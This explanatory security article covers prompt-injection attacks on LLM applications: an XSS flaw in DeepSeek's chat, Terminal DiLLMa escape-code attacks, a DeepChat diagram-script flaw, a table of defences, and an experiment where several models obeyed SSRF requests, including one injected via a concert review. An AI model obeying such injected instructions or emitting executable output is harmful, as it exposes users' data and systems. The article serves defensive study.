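*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. It analyses eleven attacks using established security principles and finds that the DeepSeek case violated two of them.

Complete mediation means that every request from an untrusted part of a system must pass a check against a security policy. Secure information flow concerns where data goes after a program gains access to it. For example, a program may have permission to read a user's location but not to send it to an outside server.

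According to the paper, complete mediation failed because the chatbot processed encoded data designed to get past input filtering. Secure information flow failed because the token could travel from the victim's browser to the attacker, a step that Rehberger described but did not include in his published code. The paper's proposed defence is to strictly separate uploaded files, which are data, from executable web code.

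The defence is sound, but the paper is wrong about where the missing check belonged. No input filter can recognise every encoding that a model might understand. A check between the model's reply and the page was more important, because the HTML was in plain form by then.

The paper also calls such systems hard to secure because nobody has a good way to separate instructions from data inside a model. That makes prompt injection hard to prevent, but DeepSeek could have prevented the XSS without solving that problem, because the page could identify which text came from the model and treat all of it as data. DeepSeek also didn't need to track secrets through the model, another hard problem the paper discusses, because the token never entered the model.

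### Flaws in other displays

For a similar attack called Terminal DiLLMa, the same paper does recommend a check on the output. Rehberger demonstrated the attack in 2024 on command-line tools that print a model's reply in a terminal, a text window. Terminals interpret ANSI escape codes, character sequences that change colours or move the cursor, as commands. In some terminals, these codes can also write to the clipboard or cause network lookups that can leak data. Rehberger showed that prompt injection could make a model produce such codes, which the terminal received as commands if the tool printed them unchanged.

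The remedy is to encode output for the terminal by replacing the invisible escape character with visible symbols, written `^[` in caret notation. The HTML encoding that protects a web page would not help, because an escape code doesn't have to contain any of the characters that are special in HTML. Developers therefore have to choose the encoding according to where the text will appear.

DeepChat, an open-source desktop program for chatting with various models, is unrelated to DeepSeek but had a more damaging flaw. The program draws diagrams from text, and its entries in the CVE catalogue describe how a script hidden in a diagram could run code on the user's computer. A desktop program may give scripts much wider access than a browser, which confines them to the page's origin.

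DeepChat's first patch was insufficient because it searched the diagram for dangerous pieces of HTML, which an attacker could write in a form that the search missed but the display still rendered. Input filters have the same weakness, so moving a filter to the output does not by itself make it reliable.

### How the defences compare

The table applies seven defences to the exploit as Rehberger published it.

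| Defence | Effect on the exploit | What it would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Probably none, unless it decodes base64 | Other encodings and wordings |
| Refusal by the model | Stops the attack when the model refuses | Attempts that succeed, and ordinary requests for HTML |
| Output encoding | The victim sees the tag as text | Unsafe addresses in Markdown links and images |
| Sanitisation | Removes the frame or its script address | Mistakes in the sanitiser, and misleading content that it permits |
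| Strict CSP | The frame appears but the script does not run | HTML that needs no script, such as a fake login form |
| HttpOnly cookie instead of localStorage | The script runs but cannot read the token | Actions within the victim's open session |
| Isolated domain | The script runs but cannot reach the chat's storage | Deceptive content, and any unsafe messages that the chat page accepts |

Output encoding is the simplest of these. The page replaces each `<` in the reply with `&lt;`, which a browser displays as `<` without starting a tag. The page can do this and still convert the Markdown, so users keep headings and bold type. But it must also check the addresses in links and images, since an address such as `javascript:alert(1)` contains no angle brackets. DeepSeek's page later failed to make this check, as N45HT's link showed.

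Sanitisation suits pages that need to accept some HTML. A good sanitiser reads the HTML as a browser would and removes everything except the tags and attributes on a short list of harmless ones. Searching for known dangers, as DeepChat's patch did, is less safe because the developer has to think of every danger.

Moving the token to an HttpOnly cookie helps, but the developer then has to add protection against cross-site request forgery. Because browsers attach cookies automatically, another site may be able to trigger requests in the user's name.

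An isolated domain, such as the one DeepSeek apparently adopted later, suits code that the user wants to run and that encoding would disable.

For ordinary replies, encoding or sanitisation should come first because it removes the flaw. A strict CSP should back it up in case of mistakes. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also consider defences in the application the most important, because they do not depend on the model complying.

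### How reliably models refuse

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian showed in an experiment how much that compliance can vary. They built TicketOracle, a test website whose AI assistant answers questions about concerts. The assistant's only tool makes the server fetch a web address. An administrative service on the same machine accepts only local requests, so the assistant can contact it but an outsider cannot.

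The experiment tested server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to places the attacker cannot reach. It did not test XSS. In April 2026 the researchers ran four direct attacks, in which the attacker typed the harmful request into the chat, against seven models. They made ten attempts per attack and model, with these numbers of successes:

| Model | Probe for internal services | Read private user records | Change or delete records | Make a change with no visible reply |
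|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers then told the models which addresses they were allowed to fetch and to refuse all others. This stopped every direct attack.

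A fifth attack was closer to Rehberger's. The researchers hid an instruction in a concert review, and the assistant read it when an innocent user asked about the concert. Without the stricter instructions, this worked six times out of ten on Llama, five times on GPT-oss and never on the other five models. With them, it never worked on GPT-oss but worked all ten times on Llama. The review was written as if it added an address to the list of permitted ones, which may have worked better on Llama when its instructions actually contained such a list.

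All ten attempts were in the same conversation, so an early refusal or success could have affected the later ones. This makes the zeros weaker evidence than if each attempt had been in a separate conversation. Even so, the differences between models are large. A website that relied on refusal could become vulnerable when its owner switched models, even if the page stayed the same.

Refusal is also a poor defense against XSS, because a model that never wrote scripts would be of little use to web developers.

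### Output handling and prompt injection in 2026

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, has a category for failures like DeepSeek's called *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. It covers insufficient checking, cleaning and handling of a model's output before another component receives it. The entry recommends treating the model like any other user, encoding its output to suit the destination, and using a strict Content Security Policy (CSP). In one of its examples, which closely resembles the DeepSeek case, a crafted prompt leads to a script running in a victim's browser. The example attributes the attack to insufficient validation of prompts, although the same entry recommends encoding the output.

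The category fell from fifth place to tenth in the August 2026 edition, the largest drop on the list, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). OWASP gave incident data a quarter of the weight in the new ranking and a vote by practitioners the rest. The ranking is relative, so the drop does not show that unsafe output has become less harmful. Concern about AI agents has grown, and "excessive agency" rose from sixth place to third.

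OWASP still ranks prompt injection as the biggest LLM risk, although it would not make the top ten on incident numbers alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Classification may also lower the count, since a database could easily have recorded Rehberger's finding as XSS.

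Newer models are harder to fool with simple tricks. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found that telling a model to ignore its previous instructions no longer worked reliably in their tests. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* predicts that persistent attackers will always get past defences that depend on the model to separate instructions from data. OWASP now advises developers to assume that an injection will eventually succeed and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go. In OWASP's (2026) announcement of the new edition, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled".

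This advice is hard to follow for an agent that sends email or runs commands, because its output has to have real effects, but an ordinary chat reply only has to be readable. DeepSeek could have made its replies safe to display by having the page turn every `<` into `&lt;`. That works regardless of why the model wrote a tag, so it doesn't require detecting attacks or solving prompt injection.
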